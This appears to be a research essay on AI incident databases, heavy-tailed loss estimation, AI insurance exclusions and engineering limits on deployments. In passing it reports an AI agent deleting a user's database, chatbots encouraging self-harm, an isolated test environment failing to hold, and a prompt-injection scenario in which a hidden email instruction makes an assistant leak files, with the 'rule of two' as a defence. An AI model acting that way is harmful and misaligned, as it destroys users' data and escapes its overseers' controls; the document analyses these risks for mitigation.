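The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID and rates the severity of each from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the tracker's June 2026 data, which covered 1,498 incidents. The AIID's own harm labels are optional and contributors fill them in inconsistently, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial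 Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

| Database | What it counts | How it grades harm | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses, grouped by editors | Optional labels | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | News events, sorted by language models | Separates actual from possible harm | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
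| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from the AIID | Ratings from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm | 1,498 incidents |

Incident totals depend on how each database groups news reports. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm by a user in the United States, or failed to discourage it. Their search of the OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news months after a death can be counted as a second incident.

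The AIID returned 12 matches for the same year, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries describing widespread behaviour, so one entry can represent a single death or tens of thousands of conversations. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million conversations about self-harm in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024. The total number of conversations about self-harm tripled over the same period, so the share with bad responses fell. Counting news stories would not have shown the scale of the problem or this improvement.

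### Grading harm without money

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses disease-surveillance methods to study 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID between July 2014 and February 2025. Analysts had graded 33 of them negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96 per cent were negligible or minor.

These grades are poor evidence about injuries because they measure impact on national security. The three incidents graded substantial involved a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe is not among them, so the 96 per cent apparently includes it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and recommend a scale designed for crashes, such as KABCO, which runs from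 deaths down to property damage.

They also tried weighting each incident by severity, with 1 point for negligible, 3 for minor, 10 for substantial and 50 for severe. The 75 incidents total 180 points. If that total counted Herzberg's death and the 2016 death of a Tesla driver as minor, regrading both as severe would raise it to 274 points, and those two crashes would account for more than a third of it.

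The MIT ratings measure harm more directly, but they are ordinal, so a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unknown amount. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. If a rating of 1 meant a loss of $1,000 and each step up added $1,000, the ten worst incidents would have cost $50,000 and the 1,166 mildest about $1.2 million. If each step instead multiplied the loss by ten, the ten worst would have cost $100 million, about 86 times as much as the 1,166 mildest. The ratings are compatible with both scenarios, but losses have a heavy tail only in the second.

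Giudici and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the incidents at each rating instead of adding the ratings up. Environmental and infrastructure harms score highest on their indices, which measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the five positive ratings. A type of harm scores highly when most of its incidents share one rating, even a low one, and almost all the direct ratings for environmental harm are low. As Giudici and colleagues warn, a high score does not by itself indicate greater severity.

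*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection, using software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. It fitted a power law to the number of reports per incident rather than to harm. A power law is a common model of a heavy tail, in which every tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. About 30 per cent of the incidents had a single report, and the average was just under five. Moffatt's claim for C$812 made international news, so coverage is a weak guide to severity.

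Even as a measure of coverage, the curve may partly reflect the software. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups, which suggests that it tends to split incidents. It also compared each report only with the 150 reports most similar in text and the 150 most similar in extracted details. The largest group has 151 reports, which is one report plus 150 others, so the search limit may have set the maximum, although Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the coincidence.

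### How to estimate the tail

With losses in dollars, the usual method is to choose a threshold, discard every loss below it and fit a power law to the rest. If u is the threshold, the chance that a loss above u also exceeds some larger amount x is

*(x / u)^(−α).*

The exponent α describes how quickly large losses become rare, and a low α means a heavy tail. Its estimate is the number of losses above the threshold u divided by the sum of ln(loss/u) over those losses. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the estimate, is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses above u.

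Suppose five losses exceed a $1 million threshold: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $3 million and $10 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 4.68, so the estimated exponent is 5 / 4.68, or about 1.07, with a standard error of about 0.48. The range within two standard errors of the estimate, 0.1 to 2.0, should contain the true exponent about 95 per cent of the time. If the largest loss had been $100 million, the estimate would have been 0.72.

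If the threshold is too low, the fit includes ordinary losses that do not follow a power law, but if it is too high, too few losses remain. Raising it to $2.5 million in this example would leave only two losses.

The table compares two exponents, again with a threshold of $1 million.

| For losses above $1 million | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share above $10 million | 1 in 16 | 1 in 100 |
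| Share above $100 million | 1 in 250 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share above $1 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Average loss | $6 million | $2 million |
| Share of the total cost that comes from losses above $1 billion | 25 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

With an exponent of 1.2, a quarter of the long-run cost comes from the largest 1 in 4,000 losses. An insurer or regulator who had never seen such a loss would greatly underestimate the average. At an exponent of 1 or below, the average is infinite, so the observed average tends to keep rising as more losses come in.

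Researchers define the exponent in two ways, so it is risky to borrow one from another study. The exponent above describes the share of events larger than a given size. The other describes the frequency of events of about a given size and is higher by one. Zhang and colleagues report 2.53 without saying which they mean. About 1 event in 340 is at least ten times the threshold if they mean the first, and about 1 in 34 if they mean the second.

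### What 1,500 incidents can tell us

Suppose a database held 1,500 incidents, about as many as the AIID, and every one had cost more than $1 million. If losses followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.2, we would expect 0.4 losses above $1 billion and have a 69 per cent chance of seeing none. With an exponent of 2, we would almost certainly see none. Seeing no billion-dollar loss would therefore hardly help us tell the two exponents apart, although such losses are 250 times as common with an exponent of 1.2.

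The smaller losses would help much more. If we knew the cost of all 1,500, the standard error would be about 0.03 for an exponent of 1.2 and 0.05 for an exponent of 2, small enough to distinguish the two easily. But the real databases contain few usable amounts. Suppose only ten of the 1,500 incidents had a published loss above $1 million, and the fit gave an exponent of 1.5. The standard error would be 0.47, and the range would run from about 0.55 to 2.45, which includes both 1.2 and 2. The implied share of losses above $1 billion would be anywhere between 1 in 45 and 1 in 22 million.

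Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 225 losses above the threshold. Even then, the share above $1 billion could be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 126,000.

More data might not show whether damage has a ceiling either. If the exponent is 1.2 and there is no ceiling, there is a 42 per cent chance that none of 1,500 losses above $1 million will exceed $500 million. An analyst might easily conclude from such data that losses were capped. A known mechanism that limits losses, such as the cap on the shop's refunds, is a better reason to believe in a ceiling.

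### Data breaches and nuclear accidents

Researchers have made such estimates in fields with better records. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) studied 2,253 data breaches that became public in the United States between 2005 and 2015. The data existed largely because state laws, beginning with California's, required organisations to notify people whose personal information had been exposed. The study found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches. A few enormous breaches had made the problem seem to be getting worse, which can happen when sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

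Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found that a log-normal distribution best fitted the sizes of data breaches. In this distribution the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, so very large breaches happen but become rare faster than under a power law. They put the chance of a breach of at least 10 million records in the following year at 31 per cent. But Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, had fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to similar data. That exponent implies an infinite average, while a log-normal distribution has a finite one. The choice of curve matters most for breaches larger than any in the data, where there were no observations to test either fit.

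Both studies measured the size of a breach by the number of records exposed, not in dollars. To estimate costs, Edwards and his colleagues had to add separate models of what a lost record costs, so the financial losses remained uncertain despite the large amount of severity data.

Nuclear accidents are rarer but have cost estimates. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the median cost of an accident fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The typical accident had therefore become clearly less expensive shortly before the industry's most expensive disaster. However, the new exponent depends heavily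 on those two events and does not show that the reforms after Three Mile Island made large accidents worse.

A severity scale with a fixed maximum cannot distinguish a disaster from one many times larger. Nuclear regulators rate events from 0 to 7 on an international scale, and both Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculated that ratings consistent with the costs would have been between 10 and 11. The MIT scale, which stops at 5, has the same limitation.

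### Why AI incidents have no reliable loss curve

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and tell others about it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as within its scope. If a harm had a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, it would have a 53 per cent chance of appearing in the database. At 50 per cent each, the chance would be under 2 per cent. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers pass most easily, while slow or thinly spread harms to poorer people are often left out.

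Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID, which draws on press coverage, with California's more complete records of autonomous vehicle collisions. Companies that test these vehicles in the state must report every collision within ten days. California received up to 22 reports a month, while the AIID recorded at most four incidents. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the AIID's count rose because of the publicity.

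This kind of selection can distort a tail estimate as well as a count. Suppose the true exponent is 2, and the chance that the press reports a loss rises with the square root of its size, from 3 per cent at $1 million to 95 per cent at $1 billion. The published losses will then have an exponent of 1.5, and an analyst will overestimate the share of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 32. If companies settle their largest losses quietly, the analyst will tend to underestimate that share instead. Without knowing how likely each loss was to become public, nobody can say which error is larger.

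Many incidents, such as the breach at Hugging Face, have no reported loss amount. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three incident databases into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the financial filings of the companies involved. US-listed companies must describe risks that matter to investors, so these filings are a natural place to look for losses. The companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that they could observe disclosures but not costs, so a company that didn't disclose an incident might have lost nothing from it or might have hidden the cost.

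In their filings, companies warned investors about the relevant type of risk, before or after the event, in 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. The filings are a better guide to the harm that companies pay for than to the harm that other people suffer. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

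Mandatory reporting may not fill the gap soon. The European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities, but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues say that California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and don't require public disclosure either. Deliberate attacks are even harder to count, because attackers don't announce them and failed attempts often go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more harmful, they concluded that they could not tell from the evidence.

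Even with honest and complete reporting, losses would take time to accumulate, and AI products change quickly. If ten losses above $1 million became public each year, collecting the 225 needed for a standard error of 0.1 would take more than 22 years. Combining losses from chatbots, cars and trading software would be faster, but the result wouldn't describe any actual product. Autonomous driving grew roughly a hundredfold during the decade that produced the 75 incidents in Abraham and colleagues' study. By the time analysts had enough losses from today's AI agents, companies would probably be selling agents with different abilities and wider access.

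## Will insurers cover AI losses, and what do their exclusions show?

Nobody has a reliable loss curve for AI, but insurers must price risks anyway and lose their own money when they misjudge one, so their behaviour is useful evidence about how large AI losses might be. In 2026 many insurers gained the option to refuse AI claims through exclusions, which are clauses that remove a type of loss from cover. These exclusions don't by themselves show that insurers think AI losses have no ceiling, because insurers exclude risks for several reasons and few of the new clauses seem to be in use yet.

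### What makes a loss insurable?

An insurer pools many customers' uncertain losses so that the total is fairly predictable. In 1982 Berliner set out eight criteria for when this works. Losses must happen by chance and often enough for the insurer to estimate their frequency. The average loss must be moderate, and the insurer must be able to bear the largest possible loss. The customer must not know or control too much that the insurer can't see. The premium must be affordable, the policy's limits must be acceptable to the buyer, and the law must allow the cover.

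*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses these to six and applies them to AI. The table gives four of its examples. "Shadow AI" means employees using AI tools without their employer's approval. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which many companies build products. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay.

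| Source of loss | Happens by chance | Calculable | Independent | Limited maximum | Affordable premium | No deliberate act or moral hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biased decisions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Shadow AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Failure of a shared foundation model | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

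These are judgements, not measurements, and the "yes" for hallucination's maximum needs care. Leung and colleagues reason that a contract or a claim limit caps the loss. That cap protects the insurer but not someone who dies after following a chatbot's advice on a drug dose, so a loss can be insurable and still be unbounded for the victim.

The average is hard to calculate because there are few claims. Leung and colleagues found no AI policy with a published record of how its claims developed, and two of the main specialist sellers had been in business for less than two policy years. Lawsuits are a poor substitute because their number is rising so quickly that an average from the early years would already be out of date. Carrier Management cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Incident counts are no better. A study by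 the insurance economist Martin Eling found that they grew by 29.7 to 62.2 per cent a year, depending on the database, but he warned against treating those figures as estimates of losses, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed study presented in RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026), examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. Misinformation dominated the incidents, but the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Even a complete count of incidents would therefore be a poor guide to the claims an insurer was likely to receive.

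Customers also influence their own losses. The online shop with the refund agent sets the largest refund the agent can approve, and it might raise that limit if an insurer covered the agent's mistakes.

An insurer can also lose money if it cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose half of its potential customers monitor their AI agents closely and have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim, while the other half do not and have a 1 per cent chance. Expected claims are $1,000 a year for a careful firm and $10,000 for a careless one. If the insurer charged everyone the average of $5,500, most careful firms would refuse to pay more than five times their expected loss, and the insurer would lose an average of $4,500 a year on each careless firm that bought cover.

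### When losses strike together

In the example above, the insurer could solve its problem by inspecting its customers. Inspection would not help if the customers were all careful but used the same faulty model.

Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, showed how little dependence between losses it takes to make insurance expensive. Their subject was natural disasters. In their example, an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a loss, and must be able to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200. If p is the chance of a loss, N the number of policies and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the insurer has to charge the expected loss multiplied by

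*1 + 2.58 × √[(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / (Np)].*

The 2.58 is the number of standard deviations above the average that the insurer must be able to cover. Kousky and Cooke calculated the results for 10,000 policies, and the same formula gives the results for a million.

| Correlation between two policies | Price with 10,000 policies | Price with 1 million policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 times the expected loss | 1.03 times |
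| 0.001 | 1.85 times | 1.81 times |
| 0.01 | 3.58 times | 3.56 times |

With a correlation of 0.001, one customer's loss raises the chance of another's from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.01, the chance rises to about 2 per cent. An insurer would struggle to detect the smaller increase in its records, but it raises the price of cover by almost half. Signing up a hundred times as many customers greatly lowers that price if losses are independent, but hardly lowers it if they are correlated.

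Customers may then stop buying. Kousky and Cooke modelled a cautious homeowner who could lose the whole value of a house. If the premium is 1.26 times the expected loss, insurance is worthwhile when the house makes up at least 37.5 per cent of the owner's wealth. At 1.85 times, the house has to make up at least 75.5 per cent. At 3.58 times, nobody buys, because the people who would value the cover enough can't afford it. Companies weigh risks differently from homeowners, but they will also go without insurance if the price is high enough.

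A shared AI model could be far worse for an insurer than these small correlations. Suppose 5,000 customers use one model, which has a 1 per cent chance a year of a fault that costs each of them $1 million. Expected claims are $50 million a year, but the insurer would need $5 billion on hand to meet the 199-in-200 standard.

If the chance of that fault were 0.4 per cent, the standard would not require the insurer to hold anything for it, because it would happen less than once in 200 years. The insurer could look profitable for decades and then be unable to pay. Kousky and Cooke point out that an insurer has little reason to care how far its losses exceed the amount that makes it insolvent. In the United States, state guarantee funds pay the claims of insolvent insurers, so the public bears part of the excess.

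The second problem in Kousky and Cooke's trinity is tail dependence, in which usually unrelated losses become extreme together. In Florida, flood and wind damage often occur separately, but a severe hurricane causes both, and the largest claims of each kind between 2002 and 2006 tended to coincide. Hurricane Katrina also produced claims for cargo, floating casinos and life insurance. An AI failure could also cross insurance lines if it exposed customers' data, gave customers bad advice and led shareholders to sue the directors. RAND identifies five ways AI could cause accumulation losses across lines.

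Heavy tails are the third problem. With ordinary losses, having a hundred times as many customers reduces the uncertainty in the average loss to a tenth. If losses followed a power law with an exponent of 1.2, the same growth would reduce it only to a little under half. An insurer can cap its own losses by limiting each policy, but the customer or the victim then bears any loss above the limit.

### Silent cover

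Many companies may already have AI cover without having asked for it, because their policies neither name nor exclude AI losses. This is called silent cover. Insurers learned about it after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, when they faced cyber losses under policies not written with cyber attacks in mind. The Lloyd's of London insurance market then required explicit wording on cyber cover in some types of property business.

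The National Law Review gives the example of an AI tool that writes up a medical consultation and invents an important detail. The doctor misses it, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor read the note and overlooked the mistake, this is an ordinary malpractice claim and the doctor's professional policy should pay. If the note had filled in a prescription with no human decision, coverage would be less clear.

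AI agents raise similar doubts about cyber policies, which usually require a security event such as unauthorised access. An agent given access to a company's network to repair weaknesses might exploit one and expose private data. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance firm Armilla, says cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorised use of credentials. After the Hugging Face breach, Mondaq published a similar warning that it is far from clear whether an agent's independent actions trigger cover under existing wordings.

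Estimates of how much AI risk is silent come largely from firms that sell or broker insurance. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risks that insurance covers are silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) attributes the same figure to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover. Aon's Kevin Kalinich co-wrote that report, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, so the two figures are probably the same estimate. PYMNTS also reports that some people in the industry think the report's warnings are overblown and help to sell new products.

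Silent cover weakens market correction, whatever its exact size. A firm whose insurer has not considered AI pays the same premium whether its agents are controlled well or badly. The insurer covers the firm's losses up to the policy limit, so the firm has less reason to fix the fault. An exclusion puts the loss back on the firm and restores its incentive to fix the fault, but only up to the value of its assets. If the firm has few assets, its victims would be worse off than under silent cover.

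### What the new exclusions remove

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for US insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08). Some insurers have written their own exclusions.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
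| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |
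| Hamilton Select's endorsement | Professional liability | Claims involving the customer's use of generative AI |
| Philadelphia Insurance's draft | Technology errors and cyber | Content that the customer creates for others with generative AI while providing services |

CG 40 47 would probably have made no difference to Air Canada in Moffatt's case, because a refund is neither an injury nor property damage. It could matter much more to a company whose chatbot contributed to a death, or to one facing a claim like Wolf River Electric's. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the Minnesota solar firm is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it.

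Berkley's exclusion is much broader, applying to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, which could include a supplier's spelling checker. That breadth may hurt the insurer in court. The National Law Review notes that if a definition is wide enough to include predictive text, policyholders can argue that the clause is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous clauses against the insurer.

### Filing is not using

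US insurers generally submit new policy forms to state regulators before using them. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that by late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. Leung and colleagues also list filings by Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia.

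The largest count comes from Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, which cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies on file across 49 states by mid-2026. That count alone doesn't show a mass withdrawal, because sixteen insurers could account for nearly all of it if each filed all three ISO forms in all 49 states, adding 147 apiece. The same article describes the rollout of AI exclusions so far as limited, and advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data loss, which insurers can also apply to AI claims.

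An insurer may file AI exclusions without planning to use them. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central. In October 2026 a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that AIG automatically adopts ISO's standard forms, which he called a common practice. Chubb also has the option to use the ISO exclusions.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of policies that contain an AI exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Gallagher reports that exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies, and Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers will adopt them. National Law Review's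 *The AI Exclusion Wave* treats rising filings as a sign of exclusions to come.

### The insurers who still offer cover

Cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI-related losses. In August 2026, Reuters reported (via Claims Journal) that they were generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. Serene Davis, head of cyber at QBE, said losses remain covered if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* also finds that cyber insurance is the steadiest source of AI cover, while the most significant restrictions have appeared in policies for directors, employers and fiduciaries.

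The size of AI losses doesn't easily explain this difference, since a cyber attack by AI agents could be among the most expensive AI incidents. Cyber insurers do have an advantage, because they already sell a product for attacks that strike many firms at once and have claims records for ransomware and data theft. Insurers of company directors have no similar record for lawsuits about AI.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, the head of its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI risks would be a "backward step", the Wall Street Journal reported. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, though he accepted that AI agents create new exposures that everyone will have to manage together. Brokers act for the buyers of insurance, so Marsh's objection is evidence of what its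 clients want, but little evidence of whether insurers can afford to provide that cover.

A small group of specialists sells cover expressly for AI:

- Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. It backs guarantees that companies give their own customers about an AI model's performance, with limits of up to $50 million.
- AIUC, which came out of stealth in July 2025, offers up to $50 million for harm by AI agents and ties the cover to an audit.
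- Armilla launched its liability cover in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.
- Testudo, which has backing from the Lloyd's market, began underwriting in January 2026.

National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that, from January 2027, Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized US firms a policy that covers cases where their AI agents exceed their authority, leak data or send money to the wrong place.

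These limits are tiny for the largest developers. A $50 million policy would have paid about a thirtieth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. According to Tufts Now (2026), Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own money for the settlement, and OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much cover as its litigation might require. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that at this scale "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits from a shortage, but OpenAI's reported difficulty supports his claim.

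The specialist policies also have gaps. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only models the customer has declared, used for their declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. The black-box exclusion might apply to most large language models. EconoFact notes that many AI policies repeat protection customers may already have.

The new cover also doesn't match the harms that people report most often. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion study described by Leung and colleagues, compared cover with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products or policy types covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs when the world no longer resembles a model's training data, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent danger. Incident records miss gradual, undramatic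 failures, so drift may cause more losses than the records suggest. Still, insurers seem to prefer covering risks they can test and define in a contract over those reported most often.

### What do the exclusions prove?

There are at least four possible reasons for an insurer to exclude AI losses, and each should leave different traces.

| Reason | What we would expect to see | What has happened so far |
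|---|---|---|
| One fault could produce claims from many customers | Exclusions or caps aimed at failures of shared models, whatever the customer's own safeguards | Some cyber insurers are discussing such exclusions, but the ISO forms apply to generative AI in general |
| There is too little data to set a price | Small limits and high prices that improve as claims records grow | Specialist limits are small, and Armilla has raised its own |
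| Existing wording is unclear | New wording that states what is covered, not just what is excluded | Cyber insurers are clarifying their policies |
| Insurers want a stronger position in negotiations | Wide filing, but exclusions that disappear for valued customers or for an extra premium | Filings are common, use seems limited, and Marsh is resisting |

The table omits fear of a single enormous loss because it is a weak explanation for the exclusions. A liability policy has a limit, so however large the disaster, the insurer pays no more than that amount, plus legal defence costs where the policy covers them separately. An insurer worried about one customer could lower the limit without excluding AI altogether. According to AI Central, Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but could not price a failure in a widely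 used model that led to thousands of claims at once.

An exclusion is poor evidence that one company's AI incident would be unbounded, though it may be evidence of accumulation risk, the risk that many policyholders claim at once. Even that is uncertain, because insurers have not yet paid for such an event. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, which led insurers to restrict terrorism cover until governments provided backstops, promises to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. The AI exclusions have come before any comparable loss. AIUC's report describes a scenario, not a forecast, with about $100 billion in direct damage, nearly seven times the size of last year's global cyber insurance market.

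Leung and colleagues call exclusion "a market response, not an insurability finding", partly because other insurers sell cover for many of the excluded risks. Chubb has the option to use the ISO exclusions, but they also list it among the insurers behind a Google Cloud programme that added an AI endorsement in 2025. It would be odd for Chubb to take part if it thought AI losses were uninsurable in principle.

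The best way to tell whether insurers exclude AI losses because of accumulation risk or thin data would be to compare the terms they offer different customers. An insurer worried about accumulation should offer better terms to a firm that uses an uncommon model or can switch quickly to a second supplier, because that firm is less likely to claim at the same time as others. An insurer worried about thin data should prefer firms that use the most popular models, because it will know more about how those models fail. Brokers see enough quotes to make this comparison, but none seems to have published one.

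Prices would help show whether an exclusion is a bargaining move. If insurers remove it for a modest extra premium, they evidently think they can bear the risk. If they refuse at any price, and so do the reinsurers who insure them, the exclusion is much stronger evidence of a loss that private insurers can't carry. An insurer that fears only a disaster could keep covering a $50,000 defamation claim and exclude a failure that affects thousands of customers. The ISO forms exclude both, which fits uncertainty about the wording or the price better than a considered judgement about extreme losses.

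Changes in coverage over time will also provide evidence. Thin data should become less of a problem as insurers handle more claims, so limits should rise and exclusions should narrow. Accumulation risk would grow if more firms came to depend on the same few models. Leung and colleagues predict that its first signs will be caps on total claims from one AI provider's failure, exclusions for such failures, or groups of companies insuring themselves. They would count their theory as wrong if a major provider failed and caused widespread losses but the insurance market was largely undisturbed.

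The CrowdStrike outage was a partial test of that kind. Even at the top of the estimated range, insured losses were only about a tenth of annual cyber insurance premiums, and insurers kept selling cover. But they could afford the losses partly because their customers bore most of the outage's cost.

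## Can a bound be built where a deployment lacks one?

Customers and insurers paid for the CrowdStrike outage, but the company's engineers limited the damage the next faulty update could do by sending new rules to a few machines first. Many AI deployments have no such limit. People have proposed three ways to make their failures survivable: restrict what the system can do, make its owner liable for disasters the system risked causing, or have insurers and governments promise to pay.

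### Caps, permissions, backups and staged release

Ordinary engineering can lower all four factors that determine the maximum cost of an incident: value per action, actions per hour, hours until someone stops the system, and the unrecoverable share of the loss.

| Limit | What it lowers | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | Value per action | Staff must handle larger payments |
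| Rate limit | Actions per hour | Service slows at busy times |
| Daily budget | Total paid out before someone steps in | Genuine payments wait when the budget runs out |
| Narrow permissions | The most that one action can destroy | The agent can do fewer jobs |
| Backups and rollback | The share nobody can recover | Storage, and any work done since the last copy |
| Staged release | The number of customers a fault reaches | Improvements and security fixes arrive later |

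If the online shop's agent issued 300 wrong $200 refunds an hour for 48 hours, the shop would lose $1.44 million even after recovering half the money. If the shop automatically stopped the agent once it had paid out $100,000 in a day, the same fault would cost at most $100,000 after recoveries, even if nobody was watching.

If genuine refunds normally total $72,000 a day, the budget rarely delays them. After a product recall they might triple to $216,000, and customers owed more than half of that money would have to wait for a person. The budget would also miss small errors that add up over time. An agent that wrongly approved one request in a hundred would pay out an extra $14,400 a day, stay within its budget, and cost the shop about $200,000 in four weeks. A cap also has to stop the software when it exceeds the limit, which Knight Capital's did not.

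*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice for limiting permissions called the "rule of two". An agent should have at most two of three powers: processing input from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches company files and sends replies has all three, so a stranger could send it a message with a hidden instruction to reply with the files. If the assistant can only draft replies, that attack fails, but someone has to send every email.

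The rule protects against attackers more than accidents. The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database needed only access to private data and the power to change it, so it could have complied with the rule. Backups like the one that saved Lemkin's data work only if the agent's login can't delete them, and they don't help once private information has leaked.

If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty rule to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines it crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down, and the company would have known within minutes. Staged release is much less useful when harm appears slowly, because a week-long stage can't reveal a fault that takes a month to cause harm.

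Limits at each firm also reduce accumulation risk. If 5,000 firms shared a faulty model, software that capped each firm's loss at $100,000 instead of $1 million would cut their insurer's worst-case loss from $5 billion to $500 million. But this assumes the limits hold, and OpenAI's isolated test environment failed to hold.

### How many firms set such limits?

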